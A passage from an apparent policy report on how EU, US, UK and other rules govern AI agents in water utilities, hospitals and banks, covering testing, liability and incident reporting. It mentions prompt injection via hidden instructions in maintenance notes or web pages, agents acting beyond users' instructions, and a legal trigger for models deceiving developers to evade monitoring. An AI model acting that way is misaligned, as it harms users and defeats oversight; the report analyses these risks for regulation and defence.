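**Access to models and tools.** The Federal Register text also requires CISA to "facilitate access" to security tools for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate", so a rural hospital has no right to one. IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that in June CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised AI platform access within days, but for partners across the federal government.

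OpenAI has made a more concrete offer to local utilities. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes a programme that gives water systems, electricity providers, regional banks and local governments access to the company's models. Cybersecurity Dive adds that a six-month pilot will train and support a group of water utilities and other public bodies. Training matters as much as access, since finding flaws is of limited use to a utility with nobody to fix them.

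**The clearinghouse.** The order also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws, check that they are real and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates companies but doesn't order them to fix anything. It also reports that the administration hadn't explained who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The omission about data protection is serious because a central list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker.

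Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much about the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but expected it to help organisations decide what to fix first. In November, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that CISA was missing from public discussion of a new White House group on AI security. Experts feared that the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

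Small water companies still depend heavily on voluntary help. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes a new group that assists rural utilities, which are among the most vulnerable operators in the country. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), security specialists Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky argue for stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones and federal support for both. Treating large and small utilities differently makes sense because a town with two water engineers can't meet a demanding federal standard without help.

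### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security agency published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, together with other US agencies and partners in the UK, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The document is guidance. It covers conventional machine learning, language models and agents, and has four principles:

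1. Understand AI's risks and train staff in them, including the risk that operators lose the skill to run the plant without it.
2. Use AI in operational technology only where it has a clear advantage over simpler methods, and settle with suppliers how the AI uses the operator's data.
3. Set up governance, test the AI before use and keep testing it afterwards.
4. Keep people in charge and make sure the system can fail safely.

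The agencies advise against relying on language models for safety decisions. They also prefer designs in which the control system sends data to the AI but the AI has no permanent route back in. An agent that sets pump speeds needs some route back, so it is harder to reconcile with this advice than a tool that only analyses readings. An operator could narrow the route by letting the agent send only a few permitted commands, through a separate controller that checks them.

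The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on more detailed guidance in April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a planned "profile" that would apply NIST's voluntary AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators specify what they need from suppliers and would cover testing, resistance to attack, "graceful degradation" (losing performance gradually instead of failing all at once) and fail-safe operation.

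The concept note also lists deterministic behaviour (the same output for the same inputs) among the sector's needs, but language models often don't provide it. Operators can work around this by letting the model propose actions and using conventional software to approve or block them. The note sets no thresholds or tests, so operators can't yet measure a product against it.

### Do the binding electricity standards reach AI?

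The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory grid reliability standards that Congress provided for in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards mostly cover the high-voltage network and larger power plants, and leave out the local lines that supply homes.

NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to AI as they do to any other software. The main test is whether a device's failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Software that opens circuit breakers in real time will usually run on equipment that meets this test, but a tool that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably won't. The EU's draft also excludes demand forecasting, though for a different reason.

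For covered equipment, companies must control access, track software changes, assess security updates and manage supplier risks. At the most important control centres, they must also test changes before making them, to confirm that the required security controls still work. These tests don't establish whether an AI agent makes good decisions, because an agent that leaves every password and firewall intact could pass and later disconnect the wrong line.

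Another NERC standard requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with certified people. A company therefore can't hand the whole job to an agent, although a certified operator may approve whatever the agent proposes. The cybersecurity standards rely on a utility being able to draw a physical and electronic boundary around its equipment, which is difficult when a model runs in another company's cloud data centre.

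Other US infrastructure has patchier rules. The Transportation Security Administration has issued binding cybersecurity directives to major pipeline and rail operators. In telecoms, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to automated systems, every five years, but they have no national cybersecurity standard like the one for electricity.

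### The UK, China and India

In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require large operators in energy, transport and water to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. Regulators commonly assess these operators against a framework that the National Cyber Security Centre updated in 2025 to cover more AI-related risks. Telecoms companies have separate binding duties under a 2021 law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends the 2018 regime to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and important suppliers. Much of the Bill's detail depends on further regulations.

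In guidance published in May 2025, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, asks companies to govern AI properly, manage its risks and make sure staff have the right skills. The guidance creates no new duties, but an energy company's licence conditions and security duties still apply when it uses AI. In May 2026, the Treasury and financial regulators issued a joint statement to financial firms on frontier AI. Its advice on fixing flaws quickly but carefully would suit a water company just as well.

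China's rules are stricter about security testing. Under regulations in force since September 2021, operators of critical information infrastructure must test their security and assess risks at least once a year. They must also go through a national security review before buying technology that could affect national security, which could include a foreign AI model. In India, the government can designate a computer system as "protected", and its operator must then appoint a security chief and carry out regular risk assessments. Indian telecoms companies have had separate binding security rules since 2024. These duties concern security, so meeting them doesn't show that an AI system controls equipment well.

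### An AI agent that runs a water company's pumps

Suppose a water company that supplies 300,000 people wants to use an agent built on a frontier model to control its pumps. Every five minutes, the agent would read tank levels, pressures and electricity prices, then set the pump speeds. Its goal would be to pump when electricity is cheap without letting the tanks run low.

In the EU, whether the agent counts as high-risk would depend on its intended purpose and on what happens if it fails. If its maker sells it only to reduce electricity bills, and a separate controller keeps pressures safe, it is probably not high-risk. The Commission's draft uses similar reasoning for pipeline maintenance, where independent safety systems keep working. If the maker also sells it to prevent dangerous pressures, it is probably high-risk, like the AI that adjusts traffic lights.

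| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | If high-risk, its provider must test it before sale against thresholds set in advance, from December 2027 | No federal AI test | No AI-specific test |
| Security | NIS2 measures, and checks that they work | Risk assessment every five years | Proportionate measures under the 2018 regulations |
| Water safety | Risk assessment of the supply system, first due by January 2029 | Water quality standards; the state may have to approve major changes to the works | Risk assessments of treatment works and the connected supply system, kept under review |

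In December 2026, none of the three expressly requires the company to try the agent on its own network before relying on it. But supplying unsafe water is unlawful in all three whatever caused it, so skipping the tests would be reckless. The joint guidance and NIST's concept note suggest most of the following:

1. Run the agent in a simulation of the network, using past data that includes a heatwave, a burst main and a power cut.
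2. Let it recommend pump speeds for several months while staff stay in control, and investigate every recommendation that would have caused harm.
3. Send the separate controller commands that are too large, too fast or in the wrong order, and confirm that it blocks them.
4. Feed the agent false sensor readings, and hide instructions in any maintenance notes it can read.
5. Cut its connection to the model and check that the pumps return to a safe setting.
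6. Have the night shift take over by hand, without warning.
7. Repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer changes the model.

The separate controller is the most valuable safeguard. At one decision every five minutes, the agent makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it makes roughly ten dangerous decisions a year. If the controller fails to block one in 1,000 of those, one gets through about once a century.

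This calculation is valid only if the agent and the controller fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty pressure sensor, they can fail together, and if the agent can change the controller's limits, the controller offers little protection. The company should therefore keep the controller's settings where the agent can't access them, which also makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over the agent to change them.

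## Who is responsible when a hospital, bank or utility builds on someone else's model?

A hospital, bank or utility that buys a finished AI product is normally a deployer under the EU AI Act, with no duty to test it. An organisation that adapts the product, or builds its own tool on a general-purpose model, can become the provider and have to do the testing. US law has no such general rule, so responsibility there depends on sector law and contracts. Agents are hard to fit into either system, especially when customers use their own agents.

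### Three ways a user becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act makes a deployer, distributor or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A bank that offers a bought-in credit-scoring tool under its own brand would be an example, although its contract with the original maker can divide the duties differently.
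2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk. A water company might do this by retraining a pressure controller on its own data in a way that the original assessment did not plan for.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. An insurer would do this if it started using a general office assistant to price life insurance.

The original maker then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

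This exception is understandable, since a company shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden. But it gives every maker of a general assistant a reason to forbid high-risk uses in its terms. A hospital that goes ahead anyway takes on all the duties with the least help. Article 25 applies from December 2027 for listed uses, along with the other high-risk rules.

### When retraining creates a new model provider

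Article 25 covers systems, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 set out a separate test for models. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

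If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a hospital that retrained a model with 200 billion parameters on 500 million tokens of medical notes would use about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/28,000 of the limit.

Almost no hospital or utility will reach the one-third limit, which spares them duties they couldn't carry out. But computing power measures the size of a change to a model and is a poor guide to its effect. A short round of retraining can weaken a model's safeguards while staying far below the limit.

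### A hospital that lets a general model rank emergency patients

Suppose a hospital pays for access to a frontier model, connects it to patient records and instructs it to rank emergency department patients by urgency. A nurse sees the list and decides whom to call next. The hospital hasn't retrained the model, so it isn't a model provider.

The hospital is the provider of a high-risk system, though, because emergency triage is a listed use and the hospital has put the system into service under its own name. If it had started from a finished chat assistant, it would also be the provider, under the third route in Article 25. The nurse's involvement doesn't change this, because the tool profiles patients and so doesn't qualify for the exception for minor tasks.

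Under EU rules, the model's developer tests for large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, while a hospital that builds a triage tool on the model has to test how well the tool ranks patients by urgency. The hospital might decide in advance that the tool may miss at most 3% of the most urgent patients. To be 95% confident that the tool meets this limit, the hospital would need about 100 urgent cases without a single miss. If one patient in 50 is that urgent, it would have to run the tool on about 5,000 past patients. The hospital would then carry out its own conformity assessment, and a public hospital would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights.

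The tool is probably a medical device too. Under EU device law, a hospital can skip outside review for software that it makes and that only it uses, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The software must still meet the law's safety and performance requirements.

In the United States, no federal law requires anyone to test the model for large-scale dangers. The exemption for software that advises doctors probably does not cover the triage tool, since a nurse with a full waiting room has little time to check the basis for each ranking. A company that sold the tool would therefore probably need FDA clearance. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far that exemption extends to a tool that a hospital builds for itself and uses across the whole hospital.

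Other US rules cover parts of the problem. Hospitals that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support care decisions. Emergency departments must also have qualified medical staff screen everyone who asks for care, so the model may set the order of the queue but can't do the screening. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, recommends local testing in voluntary guidance from September 2025. A hospital that skipped the testing could still face a malpractice claim if a patient died waiting.

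| What needs testing | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale dangers of the model | Developer, under Article 55 | No federal duty; California holds large developers to their own frameworks |
| Accuracy of the ranking | Hospital, as provider, from December 2027 | No express duty, unless the FDA requires clearance |
| Unfair differences between patients | Hospital, as part of its checks on data and risk | Hospital, through reasonable efforts |
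| Effects of a new model version | Hospital, with a new assessment if the change is substantial | No express duty, unless the FDA requires clearance |

### What the hospital needs to know and may not be told

To test the tool properly, the hospital would want several things from the model's developer:

- results on medical records in its own language, broken down by age, sex and ethnicity
- failures that other hospitals have reported
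- whether public medical test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the model's scores
- notice before the developer changes or withdraws the model, and access to the old version while the hospital tests the new one

Article 53 gives the hospital a right to only some of this. The documents that developers must give to companies building on their models cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical means needed to integrate it and, in general terms, the training data. The minimum list doesn't include evaluation results, which developers record for the authorities. Under Article 53, the hospital must be able to understand the model's limitations, so it could argue that it needs those results, but the developer could reply that they are trade secrets. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have promised to answer requests for necessary further information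 within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The parties still have to negotiate the details, and one hospital has little leverage over a developer with millions of customers. US law gives the hospital no general right to that information or access. Developers' transparency reports under California's law are public, but they concern catastrophic risk.

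Contracts can fill some of the gap, particularly when a regulator gives the customer more bargaining power. According to Reed and colleagues, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to make the supplier promise to disclose developments that could affect its performance, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. Health regulators could try the same approach, or at least publish a list of what hospitals should ask for, which would make it harder for suppliers to justify refusing. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist such promises for AI agents, whose main risk is unpredictable. Hospitals also can't ask about types of failure they don't know about.

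### Why agents strain this division of duties

Suppose the hospital now lets its triage tool order blood tests, page doctors and reserve beds. The model is the same one the developer tested, but the risks are quite different. Twenty such functions, each switched on or off, allow more than a million combinations. The developer can't test them all, and each hospital's instructions add further variation.

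Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, give a rare account of what goes wrong in practice. They are consultants who deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, and the agents settled about four in five cases on the same day. The problems came from the surroundings of the model:

- The agents ran on software accounts with far more access than any single task required, because the identity system assumed employees with job descriptions. Reviewers found permissions that nobody could justify.
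- An out-of-date policy in the agents' document store led them to demand checks that some customers no longer needed.
- The logs recorded what the agents did, but staff couldn't match those actions to the customers' cases.

Internal audit and everyday operation, rather than adversarial testing, exposed the last two problems. The case shows that a model could pass every test its developer runs and still be part of a badly controlled agent. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because it is a single deployment described by the people who built it.

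The AI Act partly allows for this. Article 14 requires more oversight of more autonomous systems, and adding a tool can count as a substantial modification. If the hospital had assessed the triage agent only for ranking, letting it order tests would almost certainly count. Rewriting two sentences of the agent's instructions could change its behaviour more, but it is much less clear whether that would count. A careful hospital would list the permitted tools and instructions in its first assessment and retest the agent whenever staff change them.

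### The argument from knowledge and control

Agents weaken a firm's ability to foresee and control its risks, and Reed and colleagues think this undermines the reasoning behind regulatory duties in general. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if one party has both knowledge and control at the same time.

An agent chooses its own means, so the user may be unable to foresee a harmful step. The firm may also be unable to say afterwards what happened, because the agent's explanation can be plausible but wrong. Some risks begin further up the supply chain, where a developer kept them confidential or never noticed them, and others appear only when several companies' products interact. A regulator would find it hard to specify in advance what a firm should do about a failure that nobody could have predicted, and hard to justify punishing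 the firm afterwards.

Firms also have a perverse incentive to monitor their agents loosely, because close monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem and makes it harder to plead ignorance.

Reed and colleagues conclude that the user should remain primarily responsible, but that suppliers should have duties too. Microsoft funded the research, though the call for duties on suppliers hardly favours the company.

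The best reply is that operators know what they have allowed an agent to do, even if they don't know what it will do. The hospital can't predict every ranking, but it can decide whether the agent can discharge a patient. A regulator can therefore require limits on access, spending caps, logs and a working off switch, and can penalise a firm that lacks them, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular accident. Reed and colleagues accept much of this, arguing that firms need technical limits on what an agent can do as well as policies for reviewing its decisions. The OCC similarly suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant greater restrictions on autonomy. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) recommends that banks establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

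Regulators have already refused to let organisations blame their automated systems. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority replied, in effect, that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

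The reply works well for agents that exceed their authority, but less well for agents that make bad decisions within it. A triage agent that can only rank patients can still put someone having a heart attack at the bottom of the list. Similarly, Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that when a bank's agent takes an unexpected step towards its assigned goal, it can create weaknesses that are hard to spot and that compound as the agent continues.

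For these cases, a regulator needs a standard of performance. Reed and colleagues propose that an agent should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard is feasible for triage, because a hospital can compare the agent's rankings with those of experienced nurses. It is harder to apply to an agent that does a job no person has done in the same way.

### Agents that customers bring to a bank

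Limits on access depend on the operator configuring the agent. A bank cannot configure an agent that a customer has obtained from another company and given a password.

The OCC's framework is mainly about how banks use AI themselves, so it offers little help to a bank deciding whether to give a customer's AI agent access. It is also written for examiners and can't be used to determine who pays for a mistake. The OCC's guidance on suppliers is hard to apply here because it covers a bank's business arrangements with other companies, and the bank may have none with the agent's maker. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include proposed new guidance on third-party risk, published for comment on 11 September.

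Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late October Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside AI agents, and three other large US banks, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, were restricting them. Most cases involved customers who had shared their login details, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had also contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

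The evidence that AI agents had gone rogue is fairly thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no such cases on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the firm blocked "not many" agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). He also wanted to keep control over "authentication and the experience", which is partly a commercial motive.

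The banks have better reason to be cautious, because many of them can't tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders say that fraud and identity controls were not designed for software acting as the customer. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mills found that most banks have therefore allowed read-only access or are moving towards it. This lets an agent see a balance but not move money, much like the budgeting apps that banks already allow.

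### Who bears the loss?

For US consumers, the main law is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It limits a customer's losses from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss or theft, and generally to $500 after that. A customer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows it can lose more.

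These limits don't apply if the customer gave someone the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds the authority the customer gave them. If a customer tells an agent to buy a flight for under $400 and it spends $4,000, the customer probably bears the loss.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
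|---|---|
| The agent used a shared password and overspent | The customer |
| The agent did so after the customer had told the bank to stop accepting it | The bank |
| A criminal stole the password from the agent's maker | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it promptly |
| Hidden instructions on a web page made the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |

The last case is difficult because the agent had the password legitimately but a criminal caused the payment. Software also arguably isn't a "person" under Regulation E, in which case a court would have to decide whether the customer gave the password to the company behind the agent. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such questions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

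In November, before the courts had settled who is liable, Wells Fargo updated its terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). By December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers in this way, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports. Where a customer shared a password and the agent overspent, such a term mostly restates Regulation E. But a contract can't take away the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank that relied on the term to refuse a refund after a theft would have a weak legal case.

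A customer could also try to recover the money from the agent's maker, though the maker's terms will often limit what it owes. Businesses have less protection than consumers because Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts. If a hospital's AI purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier, the hospital will usually have to get the money back itself.

EU banks have less freedom to block agents, because the EU's payment services law requires them to let licensed firms view an account or start a payment when the customer consents. Those firms must identify themselves to the bank. An agent company could therefore insist on access if it had a licence, but not if it had none and its agent simply logged in with the customer's password.

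## Who must report an AI incident, to whom, and how fast?

A hospital, bank or utility whose AI fails will usually have to report the failure under rules that don't mention AI. Most sector laws on faulty devices, computer failures and data breaches are already in force, with deadlines from one hour to about a month. The reporting duties written for AI are newer and narrower. The EU's duty for high-risk systems probably hasn't started yet, and California's covers only model developers and a short list of extreme events.

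### The four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. If any part is missing, an authority can't enforce the duty in practice. For instance, a company that must report "promptly" is never clearly late. EU data protection law has all four parts. A company must tell a named authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours or risk a fine.

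Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions across twenty jurisdictions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Six set a fixed deadline, and 19 state no consequence. Only three include both a fixed deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU AI Act, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts.

India deliberately left penalties out of its planned national database of AI incidents so that companies would be less afraid to report. Aviation investigators work on a similar no-blame principle. This makes sense for learning from mistakes, but it relies on the goodwill of companies that may have a lot to lose by reporting.

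Even a duty with all four parts can produce reports that nobody uses, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also looks at whether authorities share the reports with each other or the public, and whether they have published any record of handling a real incident.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has the main duty to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) repeats this definition in its draft guidance.

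The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these time limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries
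- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for anything else

These deadlines are maximums, so a provider that establishes a likely link between its system and the harm on day three must report then. It can send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This could be difficult for the maker of a product built on a frontier model, because the model's developer may replace the model in the meantime. The product maker would need an agreement that keeps the old version available.

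A hospital or utility that uses the system must immediately tell the provider about an incident. If it can't reach the provider, it must make the report itself. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without a reply, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority when the same company developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it. Critical infrastructure systems, most systems provided by banks, and regulated products such as medical devices are exceptions, so national authorities will receive most reports from the three sectors.

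Those authorities may not receive many reports, because Article 73 has two large carve-outs. Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers other incidents. The same limit applies to listed high-risk uses if the provider is already subject to an equivalent reporting law. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance treats NIS2 as equivalent, and A&O Shearman says the same of DORA for financial firms. A bank whose own credit-scoring system crashed would report under DORA, and would report under the AI Act only if the system had also breached fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against applicants. A software company that sold the same system to banks may not be subject to DORA's reporting rules, and would then have to report every kind of serious incident under the AI Act.

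The exemptions spare companies from reporting one event twice, but they also mean that the authorities responsible for AI will hear about few of the failures that injure patients or stop services.

The better reading of the amended Act is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027. The amendment postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, but its duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk is among those postponed. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) put a draft out for comment that September.

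### What model developers must report

Article 55's duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for developers that signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* covers the reporting template the Commission published in November 2025 and stresses that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

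| Event involving the model | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

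California's Senate Bill 53 has fixed deadlines in the statute itself. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Freshfields note, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

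1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The last one doesn't count if the model did it in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Every three months, large developers also have to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, as METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, explains.

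From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will use California's definition of an incident but allow only 72 hours to report one. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version had tied reporting to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Illinois passed a third, similar law in July 2026. KPMG lists the same kinds of incident for all three states, but only Illinois requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices (Dunne, 2026).

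### What these triggers miss

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether such rules would catch the incidents they were written for. They built an eight-step procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied it to ten incidents, from a state-backed hacking campaign to an alleged poison plot. Under this procedure, five needed a full response, two needed an alert and three needed neither. The cases that were hard to classify pointed to weaknesses in the AI Act and SB 53.

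Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can detect the theft but may never hear about an injury that someone causes with the copy a year later. Under SB 53, the theft alone isn't reportable, and only the deception trigger requires no injury or damage. Health authorities, by contrast, must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, regardless of the patient's condition. The EU Code is better than SB 53 here because theft of the weights is enough to require a report within five days, but the Code isn't binding by itself.

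Neither law adds small incidents together. If a triage tool wrongly ranks one patient in each of forty hospitals, each case may look like an ordinary mistake, and no hospital knows about the other thirty-nine. DORA handles this better by requiring a financial firm to assess minor incidents as one when two or more occur within six months with the same apparent cause.

The thresholds are also either vague or very high. "Serious harm to a person's health" has no measurable cutoff. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below that threshold. One injury is enough for two of SB 53's other triggers, but their example wouldn't meet those either.

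Some harm does not occur as a distinct incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of risks such as psychosis or mania. This harm has no start date from which to count a 15-day reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure a normal rate and report unusual rises, much as banks do with fraud losses. This would first require agreed definitions, because each developer currently measures something slightly different.

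They also found that no binding AI framework requires reports of near misses, and Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The EU Code defines a near miss but leaves the developer to judge whether it is serious enough to report. South Korea's financial guidelines are voluntary but stricter, since a mere concern that an AI incident could spread through the financial system should prompt an immediate report.

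The gap matters because developers see most of the warning signs and have the least reason to share them. The ten incidents show that a company could follow both laws and still not report something an authority would badly want to know. The study can't show how many events go unreported, because it covers only ten incidents, which the researchers chose and scored themselves.

### Deadlines in healthcare, finance and infrastructure

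None of the triggers below mentions AI. An AI failure counts if it does the same damage as any other failure.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does the trigger mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | Manufacturer to national authority | Death or serious decline in health that a device caused or might have caused | 2 days for a serious public health threat; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 15 otherwise | No |
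| US medical devices | Manufacturer to FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | No |
| US medical devices | Hospital to FDA and manufacturer | Death; serious injuries normally go to the manufacturer only | 10 working days | No |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firm to its supervisor | Major incident in its computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware; then further reports | No |
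| US bank rule | Bank to its federal regulator | Computer incident that materially disrupts the bank or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | No |
| NIS2 (EU) | Operator to national cyber authority or response team | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours; fuller report at 72 hours; final report a month later | No |
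| US electricity standards | Grid company to the industry's information centre and CISA | Compromise of covered systems, or an attempt | 1 hour; end of the next day for attempts | No |
| CIRCIA (US) | Infrastructure operator to CISA | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | No |
| China | Operator of critical information infrastructure to its sector authority and the police | Network security incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour; 4 hours for most other network operators | No |

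CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, doesn't require operators to report incidents until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026. Operators should check the rule's current status before relying on either CIRCIA reporting deadline.

When the reporting period starts matters nearly as much as how long it lasts. A US bank has 36 hours from when it determines that an incident is serious enough to report, so a bank that takes three days to decide still has 36 hours left. DORA prevents most of this delay by requiring firms to report within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident.

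Several of these older rules already cover near misses. A device manufacturer in the EU or the US must report a fault that could have killed someone, and a US grid company must report a failed intrusion attempt. A near-miss duty for AI would therefore have legal precedent. It would need a severity cut-off, because a company running thousands of agents may block minor unauthorised actions every day, and no authority could read that many reports.

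### An agent fault that cuts off a city's water

Suppose an AI agent controls the pumps for a city's water supply. A vendor built it on a frontier model and sold it to the water company. At 6 a.m. on a Monday, the agent shuts down the pumps by mistake, and the water stays off until noon. While trying to diagnose the problem, the agent posts a file of customers' names and identity numbers on a public forum. Staff discover both problems at once. Nobody is hurt, and no attacker is involved.

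The table shows the reports due, assuming that the US company is a private business in California.

| Due | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | NIS2 early warning to the national cyber authority | Notice to customers and contact with the state's drinking water regulator, if low pressure could have let contamination in |
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | Fuller NIS2 report; data breach report to the data protection authority | CIRCIA report to CISA, if the final rule is in effect and covers the fault |
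| Without undue delay | Notice to customers, if the leak puts them at high risk | No separate report |
| Within 30 days | No separate report | Notice to customers whose data strangers probably obtained; the state Attorney General follows within 15 days if there are more than 500 |
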